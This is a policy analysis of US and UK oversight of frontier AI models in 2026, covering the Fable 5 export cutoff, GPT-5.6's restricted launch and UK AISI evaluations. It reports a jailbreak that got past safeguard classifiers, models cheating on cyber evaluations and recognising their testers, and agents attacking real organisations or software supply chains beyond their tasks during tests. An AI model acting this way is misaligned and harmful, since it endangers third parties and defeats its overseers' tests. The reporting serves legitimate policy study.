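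The argument from speed is weaker than it looks, because the government already had a way to test models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, pointed out that companies could share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, with no new law or legal authority. The NSA's expertise is a better reason for the order, though the government could also have lent NSA specialists to CAISI.

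The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The Center for American Progress has nearly the opposite worry and argues, in an article by Conner, that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. A company will think hard before refusing a request when officials have just taken another company's models off the market.

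The law supports the administration's description. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, explains that the president could not have created a compulsory licence without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. But the GPT-5.6 launch supports Conner's view. Altman said OpenAI had changed its plans because the government asked, and the company waited for officials before it launched more widely. That is only one case, and outsiders don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. It is probably legal but risky for a company to refuse the government.

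Both worries can be justified at once, because a company in favour with the White House might skip the review without consequence while another faces export controls. Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk and the company had sued. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute in New York, suggested that the June action against Anthropic might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

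For a foreign customer, an informal system is in some ways worse than a licensing law, which would normally set out conditions, deadlines and a way to appeal. A bank in Frankfurt could plan around those rules, but with GPT-5.6 it could only wait for an announcement.

### Which results remain secret

The 2023 order set its reporting threshold as a published amount of compute, so a foreign official could estimate whether a model was subject to American reporting rules. Outside researchers routinely make such estimates. Nobody abroad can estimate whether a model meets a classified threshold of cyber capability.

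The new threshold may still be a better measure of danger than a compute limit. De Mooy, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (2026), notes that better algorithms and further training can make a model more capable without pushing it over such a limit. But she doesn't accept that the whole system must be secret. For decades, export-control rules have included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The government could likewise publish the broad capability categories that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret.

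Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. Developers could train models to do well on a published test, and a detailed report on how a model broke into a power company would be useful to attackers. But disclosing the number of reviews, their length and their outcomes seems unlikely to help attackers. De Mooy proposes publishing these as annual statistics, with prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction.

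Such statistics would help a foreign government a little. If it knew that American agencies had reviewed a model for 30 days and released it without conditions, it would have some reason for confidence. At present it can't conclude anything when the agencies publish nothing, because an unreviewed model and one that did badly may look the same from abroad.

The order allows the government to share its assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It doesn't limit this to Americans, so a foreign researcher could in principle receive one, but it creates no procedure for asking. Results from the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July also became public, even after CAISI's own reports had stopped. However, that test covered a Chinese open-weight model, and a government that wants to know about American models needs the missing results more.

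### Who gets a head start on fixing flaws

A hospital with early access to a covered model can use it to search its own systems for weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. The order does not reserve this advantage for American organisations, but Trump describes his policy in it as an "America First cybersecurity effort", and its examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Foreign operators will probably get this access later, if at all.

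Organisations can't find out whether they qualify for access, because there are no published criteria. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access in August. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Then the operator of a payment network in Nairobi could at least see whether it had any chance of qualifying, and its government would have specific criteria to negotiate over.

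The head starts so far have been short. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before its public launch. The first users of Mythos had it for about two months before Anthropic released a public version with more safeguards, but that was the company's decision and came before the order. A two-week delay matters little to an organisation that takes months to install a patch, but more to one that updates its systems daily. A six-month head start for partners, which the order allows, would matter to nearly everyone.

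However, other countries also get the patches when American partners find flaws in shared software. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate this work, though the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. Attackers can study a patch to learn what flaw it fixes, so a country that is slow to install it may be at greater risk for a while after its release.

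The NSA's leading role gives foreign governments another reason for caution. The agency breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and it cannot use a flaw for spying once everyone has patched it. The order mentions limits on how the government may use the models it receives, but any details would be in the unpublished framework. Although there is no public evidence that the NSA has withheld a flaw found through these reviews, a foreign government would be unwise to assume that it will hear about every one.

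A statement on encryption on 2 December showed how uneven this knowledge can be. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), Cairncross's office, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the affected systems. The administration said it was working with critical infrastructure providers to make sure they had the information they needed.

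Withholding the names may well have been prudent while repairs were under way. But a foreign central bank that relies on the statement alone knows only that something it uses might be weaker than it thought. It must either trust the American assessment or ask its own cryptographers to look for a problem without knowing where to start. The agencies may have told some allies more in private.

### Risks outside the cyber threshold

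According to the Center for American Progress's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report divides the risks of frontier AI into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The order's benchmark covers one kind of misuse. It would not measure whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, although Anthropic said in September that it had shut down several attempts to use Claude for research that could have contributed to one. It also might not test whether a model resists shutdown or deceives the people supervising it.

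The narrow threshold may not exclude many models from review. General-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so one that is exceptionally good at biology will often be good at hacking too. But the NSA may not test the biological capabilities of a model that qualifies for review on cyber grounds. CAISI can still test them under its own agreements, though with a small budget and no public reports. A middle power that cares most about biological weapons therefore shouldn't treat a completed American review as evidence that a model is safe from that risk unless it has seen the tests.

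The threshold also measures a model's capability, whereas the Medicare breach depended on an agent's behavior. According to OpenAI, the attack wasn't very sophisticated, so a test of advanced hacking ability might have revealed little about the danger. The review could also miss such a case because the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release to partners, and OpenAI was using its agent internally. A developer may ask about a model still under development, but unless the unpublished framework goes further than the order, a company could run such an agent for months without any review.

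De Mooy points to a related gap. Agents increasingly work in groups, calling on one another and on outside tools, and a benchmark of a single model can't show how a group of agents will behave.

### Sharing with allies

Executive Order 14409 does not mention allies or other foreign governments as recipients of models, test results or warnings, but it doesn't forbid sharing with them. Officials could pass on classified findings through existing intelligence partnerships, such as the Five Eyes arrangement with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The intelligence agencies that received the findings might not be able to give them to the ministry that buys the software or the regulator that oversees hospitals. Countries without such a partnership, including most middle powers, would have to make their own arrangements.

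The nondisclosure terms could be another obstacle. Developers give the government access on condition that it protects their confidential information and intellectual property, and they might object if it shared details with another state. The order leaves those terms to the framework.

A government could instead ask the developer directly. Britain has its own agreements with American companies and has tested models jointly with CAISI. Altman told Axios in September that working closely with safety institutes "in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere" would become more important. But Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Until someone publishes the answer, an official in Ottawa or Tokyo who asks for early access to a covered model can't be sure the company is allowed to agree.

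## What happened when the US cut off foreign access to two models in June 2026?

In spring 2026, Anthropic decided, in consultation with the US government, which foreign organisations could use its strongest model, Mythos Preview, which it supplied through Project Glasswing. About 50 partners joined in April and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

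On 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. They included power, water and healthcare companies, and vendors and non-profits whose software many governments use. Anthropic didn't name the countries, but the Financial Times named fourteen: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites the Financial Times list via TechCrunch. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also due to join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

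The partners were organisations in these countries, although the countries themselves are often called partners. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the announcement gave the countries' governments no say in whether access continued.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, was open to the public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

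According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch, and none had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. US officials learned of the findings. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

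At 5.21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign employees in its American offices. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern. Within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer, American or foreign. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

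Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An address or a payment card doesn't show someone's citizenship. Many requests also reach a model through another company's software, so the developer may not know who typed them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned businesses that they might have to control these indirect routes too, including sales platforms and automated agents that call the model without anyone choosing it.

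### How serious was the jailbreak?

Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic called the shutdown a misunderstanding and later tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

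The company ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but they have some outside support. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. If that is right, the order did little to keep the technique from attackers, who could have used GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted, or a Chinese model outside its authority.

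Nobody had an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how much work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scores could help officials respond proportionately, though they would be more persuasive if someone other than the developer assigned them.

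### How access returned

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic and the government reviewed the Amazon report together. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter contained no exemption for Fable 5.

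The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
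| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with Anthropic still seeking access for other US and foreign partners |

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often than before during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

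Anthropic also committed to give US officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, send them its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for government testing. The announcement includes no similar commitments to other governments, only a hope that the arrangement might become a template for global coordination. Foreign users regained access to Fable 5, but the gap between what their governments know and what the US government knows probably widened over the month.

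### Can using a model over the internet be an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department normally does this through published rules, but it can also use an "is-informed" letter to privately notify one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

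Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, but it covers many of the researchers at AI companies. Rozenshtein points out that the order might have barred some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

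Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground would fit if Chinese intelligence officers had posed as ordinary customers, but it is much harder to see how it covers a user such as a hospital in Toronto. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it to control access worldwide.

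The most contested step was treating remote use as an export, since a remote customer never receives the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies relied on that advice, and it was still on the department's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been needed if the law already covered it.

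Rozenshtein considers what the government might have been controlling. The model's weights are the easiest fit, because they are technology that someone could carry abroad, but a control on weights wouldn't affect customers who only use the model remotely. The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, since the regulations cover information needed to develop or use items such as hacking tools. Most answers don't contain such information, so a ban on all foreign use makes sense under this theory only if the safeguards can't block the dangerous ones. The legal argument therefore depends on how serious the Amazon finding was.

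Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. Rozenshtein thought the government's legal case was at least plausible, but Mayer Brown's analysis gives several reasons a court might doubt it. Courts seldom settle such questions in 18 days, so even a customer with a strong case would probably have gone without the model for as long as the controls lasted.

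Export law also helps explain why the order applied only to foreigners. Christakis looked for a power that would have let the administration withdraw the models from Americans too, and found none that was clear and immediately usable. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software the way a medicines regulator can recall a drug. In the 1990s the government likewise restricted exports of strong encryption while leaving Americans free to use it.

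Those encryption controls had largely collapsed by 2000 because people could copy and publish the code. A hosted model is far easier to control. Anthropic held the only running copies of Fable 5 that customers could reach, so the US could cut off foreign access with one letter to the company.

### The 2025 plan to sort countries into tiers

The US government had already tried a more systematic approach. A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), the first American rule to put model weights under export control. The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later chose for its own law.

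The framework sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips without the new licences. Countries under a US arms embargo faced an almost complete ban. All other countries got national quotas on the total computing power they could import. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls these quotas unprecedented. Woodward and Rogoyski note that some of the strongest criticism came from allies in the middle tier.

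The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before its main obligations took effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation. Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. The administration did not replace the rule with another framework, and the 2018 act remained available.

For a bank in one of the eighteen favoured countries, the June 2026 letter was harsher than the 2025 rule in two ways. The rule controlled model weights but did not cover remote use, so the bank could have kept sending requests to an American model. The letter also put all foreigners in one category, whereas the rule treated close allies differently from China. For a country in the middle tier, the comparison is less clear, because the rule would have limited its chip imports indefinitely, while the letter cut off its access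 to two models for less than three weeks.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with restricted access on 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter. Accounts differ on how far the government forced the restriction. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is more restrained. OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that it was starting, at the government's request, with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI didn't mention an order, a licence or a government veto over individual customers. It called the limit a short-term step and the best route to a wider release within weeks, but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

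The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. If a company gives officials a list of names and waits for objections, it can truthfully say that it shared the list, and a reporter can reasonably say that officials approved it. OpenAI's statement establishes that the company agreed to a government request, but not that the government barred the release. OpenAI had also rated the flagship version, Sol, below "Critical", the level of cyber danger at which its strictest rules apply, so the request can't have been based on the company declaring an emergency.

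OpenAI announced no nationality rule, and the limit kept out most Americans as well as most foreigners. It also disrupted customers less than the Anthropic order did, because they waited 13 days for a new product but nobody lost a tool they were already using. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, some businesses had built it into their daily operations, and their work stopped partway through. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts, because Anthropic was obeying the law.

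### How other governments reacted

The angriest reactions came from politicians, many of whom held no government office. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister running for president, wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", Euronews (2026) reported. Jordan Bardella, from the French far right, urged support for Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, from the far left, spoke of a digital colony. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, was more measured. According to Techstrong IT, she accepted that the United States had real security concerns but said Europe couldn't keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off.

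President Emmanuel Macron made much the same complaint and looked for a way round the ban. On 17 June he led talks at the G7 summit in Evian on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI attended, and Macron planned to press for European access.

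Nine days later the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners, but only American ones. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners. The talks may have helped to bring Fable 5 back sooner, but the public record doesn't show whether they did. The administration had its own reasons to end the dispute, since a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry.

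European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the episode further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and that security measures shouldn't discriminate against partners. The Commission had presented a package of measures on technological sovereignty only days before the cut-off, as Electron Libre points out. In France, the AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published proposals for European autonomy on 15 June. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the cut-off a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

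These responses were statements, talks and proposals, and none gave European users a right to notice or an appeal if the US cut off access again. Only Washington could grant that right. The exemption, the lifting of the controls and the new safeguards all came from discussions between the US government and an American company.

### Was it a kill switch?

Many European commentators used the phrase "kill switch", and Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that Washington had effectively used one for the first time. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly conclude from the June cutoff that the US government can withdraw a hosted frontier model by administrative order at any time, without notice and without regard to alliances.

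The facts largely support them. The government published no criteria and didn't consult its allies. Britain lost access to Fable 5 even though UK AISI had helped test its safeguards. But "at any time" overstates how free the government was. Its legal authority was doubtful, a customer was suing, and the ban was hurting an industry the administration wanted to promote. The ban also covered only the two newest models. A ministry that had used Fable 5 for the three days after its release could go back to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model the week before. The ban therefore fell far short of cutting off a country's access to AI, although the government's legal theory didn't limit it to two models.

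Christakis argues that it is wrong to read the cutoff as anti-European. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to take the models down for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, it turned to export controls, which apply to foreigners. On this view, the foreign-person wording was a by-product of the law available to the government.

This is a persuasive account of what happened on 12 June. The letter made no exceptions for allies, although export law allows them, as the 2025 framework showed. Exempting allies might have helped Anthropic keep the models running in much of the world, and officials apparently wanted the opposite. The government had legal power over the models because they had foreign customers, and barring those customers was a way to shut the models down for everyone.

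Some observers saw the order as further punishment of Anthropic, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The administration was already fighting the company over military use of its models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is consistent with the observers' suspicion, though no public document proves it.

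Neither version should reassure allies much. If Washington had cut them off to get something from them, they could have bargained or retaliated. But they can do little to prevent a quarrel between the White House and a company in San Francisco, and being good allies doesn't protect them from its effects.

Fable 5 came back quickly, with a fix for the reported flaw, and others see the episode as a short disruption that was put right. Anthropic spoke of a constructive resolution, and Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). But the government did not fix the process behind the cutoff. Three weeks later, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States still had no trusted, standard way to evaluate a frontier model's security risks,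 and no proportionate remedies for the risks it found. The Council on Foreign Relations also pointed to the lack of a legislative framework, which leaves the government to improvise with laws written for other purposes. The government lifted the controls without settling whether remote use is an export, so Commerce could send another such letter.

The harm to America's reputation may last longer than the ban. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers and that Chinese open-weight models will benefit. That is plausible, but those models were already attractive because they were cheap, so it will be hard to tell how many customers switched because of the ban.

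### Allies and American customers

The letter restricted access for non-US users, as the French AI and Digital Council said, but for the first two weeks nationality made no practical difference to customers. A water company in Ohio lost Fable 5 at the same time as one in Lyon. Those two weeks therefore don't show that Washington puts its own users first, though other parts of the episode might.

The better evidence comes from 26 June, after which a French engineer employed by an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 but a power company in France could not, however trustworthy it was. The exemption depended on the employer's nationality, even though an unpatched flaw in shared software is equally dangerous in both countries. American agencies may simply have found American organisations easier to vet quickly. Whatever the reason, an ally has to plan for American organisations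 getting access first in an emergency.

It is hard to judge how much the foreign partners lost. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to only a few Glasswing partners before the order, so many of those abroad may never have had it. Anthropic said that all its other models were unaffected, so the foreign partners should have kept Mythos Preview. However, Mayer Brown describes the licence requirement more broadly, as covering the company's "Mythos and Fable models". If the partners did keep Mythos Preview, their defences probably suffered little in 18 days.

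The order also fit poorly with American policy towards China. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, pointed out that the same government favoured selling advanced AI chips to China while barring Britain from America's best models. The chips would help a rival build its own models, which most of the countries cut off by the order cannot do.

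## How does the UK test models built abroad, and what limits its access?

Britain has gone further in testing AI models itself than any other country without a nationally owned frontier developer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that UK AISI had tested over 30 models by April 2026. UK AISI often gets access to a model before its public release, but only because the developer agrees. In September 2026 the White House asked two developers to delay Britain's access.

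### Money, staff and agreements

UK AISI is a research organisation within the British government's science department. It is not a regulator (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026), and it can't make a company hand over a model or fix one.

The institute has more money than any other government body of its kind. The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI, which has $10 million a year, implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about two years' funding at the previous rate, though the yearly increase depends on how long the money has to last.

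By May 2024, the institute's technical team had more than 30 researchers. That month, the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, near the developers. It still attracts strong technical staff although it pays less than the companies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

The UK's agreements with developers are voluntary. It has long-running collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and began working with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. The DeepMind agreement includes access to the company's proprietary models, data and ideas, according to the company's announcement, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces.

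A committee of MPs raised concerns about this arrangement in 2024, after reports that some developers had not provided the early access they had agreed to at Bletchley Park, Computer Weekly reported. The government later promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By November 2026 the institute still had no such powers.

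### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

Before an evaluation, the developer and the testers negotiate which version of the model the testers will get, for how long, and with which safeguards. Outside evaluators may have from less than a week to more than 20 working days before a release, and sometimes they have no time at all. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model and repeat runs that went wrong, but a long evaluation takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a launch.

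The results also depend on which version of a model the institute tests. In November 2025 it reported on a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, a copy from one point in the model's development. A developer can keep changing a model after handing over a snapshot, so the results may not hold exactly for the version customers get.

The next question is how much of the model the testers can see. Each level in this table includes the ones above it.

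| Access | What testers can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface, safeguards on | How the model behaves for customers, and how hard its safeguards are to bypass | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Safeguards switched off | Roughly the most the model can do, for example against a computer network | Why it acted as it did, and whether it was holding back |
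| The model's written reasoning | Whether it planned to cheat, misread its instructions or suspected a test | Anything that influenced the answer but isn't in the written reasoning |
| The weights and internal activity | Whether there are signs of hidden knowledge inside the model, and how retraining changes it | How other versions behave, and how the developer uses the model internally |

If a model refuses to help with an attack, a tester with an ordinary account can't tell whether it is unable or merely unwilling. An unwilling model could still help someone who gets past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report*.

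Testers need to see a model's reasoning because a score alone can mislead them. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut may score well without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. A model might also behave differently if it knows who is watching. In an experiment published in April 2026, the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment, but the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

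The tasks range from short exercises to long simulations. In a "capture the flag" challenge, an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Other tests measure a model's knowledge of biology and chemistry, or check whether it would sabotage research on AI safety. Specialists also try to get past the models' safeguards.

Testers run the same task many times because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They must also decide how much computing power to allow for each attempt. The institute has found that raising the usual limits changes a model's measured capability, so a result obtained under a low limit is closer to a minimum than to a true measure of what the model can do.

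After testing a model, the institute tells the developer what it found and suggests ways to reduce the risks. The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, said in 2024 that it would publish a selection of results, leaving out proprietary information and anything sensitive for national security. It would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It did not intend its evaluations to label a system "safe" or "unsafe", according to techUK (2024), a trade association. Officials in other countries therefore can't treat a completed British test as approval, or the lack of a published report as a warning.

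### What the tests have found

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, summed up two years of tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. Safeguards also improved, and the time the institute's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak grew about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the specialists could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, and several hours of work is not much of an obstacle to a well-funded attacker.

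The institute's best-known test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. A later version did so in six of ten. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's multi-step simulations.

With only ten attempts, the jump from three successes to six is imprecise. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear in about three comparisons out of ten. The first result is more informative than the difference, because it showed that a model could complete such an attack at all. A simulation also can't reproduce everything about a real company, where someone might notice the intruder partway through.

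In September the institute tested what models would do without being asked. It put a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, The Next Web reported.

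This result is more relevant to cases like the Medicare breach than a test of hacking skill is. The rates come from particular simulated situations without the usual filters, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how often its own AI agent will attack somebody. But a more than fourfold rise from one model to the next is a good reason for a foreign buyer to ask OpenAI what it has done about the behaviour. The institute published the comparison on 28 September, after OpenAI had released Astra.

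### The July tests that reached real organisations

The institute's own testing also caused an incident in July 2026. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts at two cyber challenges using agents with internet access. In ten of the attempts, about 8 per cent, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted nineteen such actions, seventeen by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

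According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm. On 28 July, the last day of the tests, staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving their systems. They declared an incident and stopped the evaluation.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the institute listed five factors that may have contributed. It had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and turned off some of the developers' cyber safeguards, and it had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. That last omission only partly excuses the models' behavior, since a human contractor hired to solve a puzzle wouldn't need to be told not to attack strangers. The split of seventeen to two shouldn't be read as a ranking of the two models, because one agent can take several actions in a single run.

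On 1 October the institute described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work still to do. The July incident matters to any government that wants the same kind of access. Switching off a model's safeguards makes a test more informative but also more dangerous, so a developer can reasonably ask whether a foreign laboratory can contain the model. If Britain's well-funded institute failed to do so, a new one with a small staff will have to work hard to convince developers that it can.

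### Did the results change anything?

The British government describes the effects of the AI Security Institute's tests mostly in general terms. According to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute's findings help companies strengthen their safeguards and decide how to release models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, write that evaluations before release have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities.

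None of these accounts identifies which flaw a developer fixed in which model, or names a release that a company delayed or changed at the institute's request. Such cases may well exist, since companies and testers have good reasons to keep the details of a flaw private. But without public examples, outsiders can't tell whether the institute has influenced any major decision or has mainly helped with improvements that developers were happy to make.

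The case of Anthropic's Fable 5 shows the limits of a good test result. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute had early access to both Fable and Mythos (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute found no universal jailbreak for Fable, but a search for one can miss a narrow bypass like Amazon's. The British tests therefore did not settle the question that led Washington to withdraw the model.

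The effect on the British government itself is much easier to trace. After testing Mythos Preview, the institute estimated that frontier models' cyber capabilities were doubling every four months rather than every eight. Within days, ministers used the finding in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* to warn companies about the growing danger. Britain learned of the threat from its own measurements and didn't have to rely on Anthropic's description of its product.

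### Why was access under threat in autumn 2026?

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI beforehand. This was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

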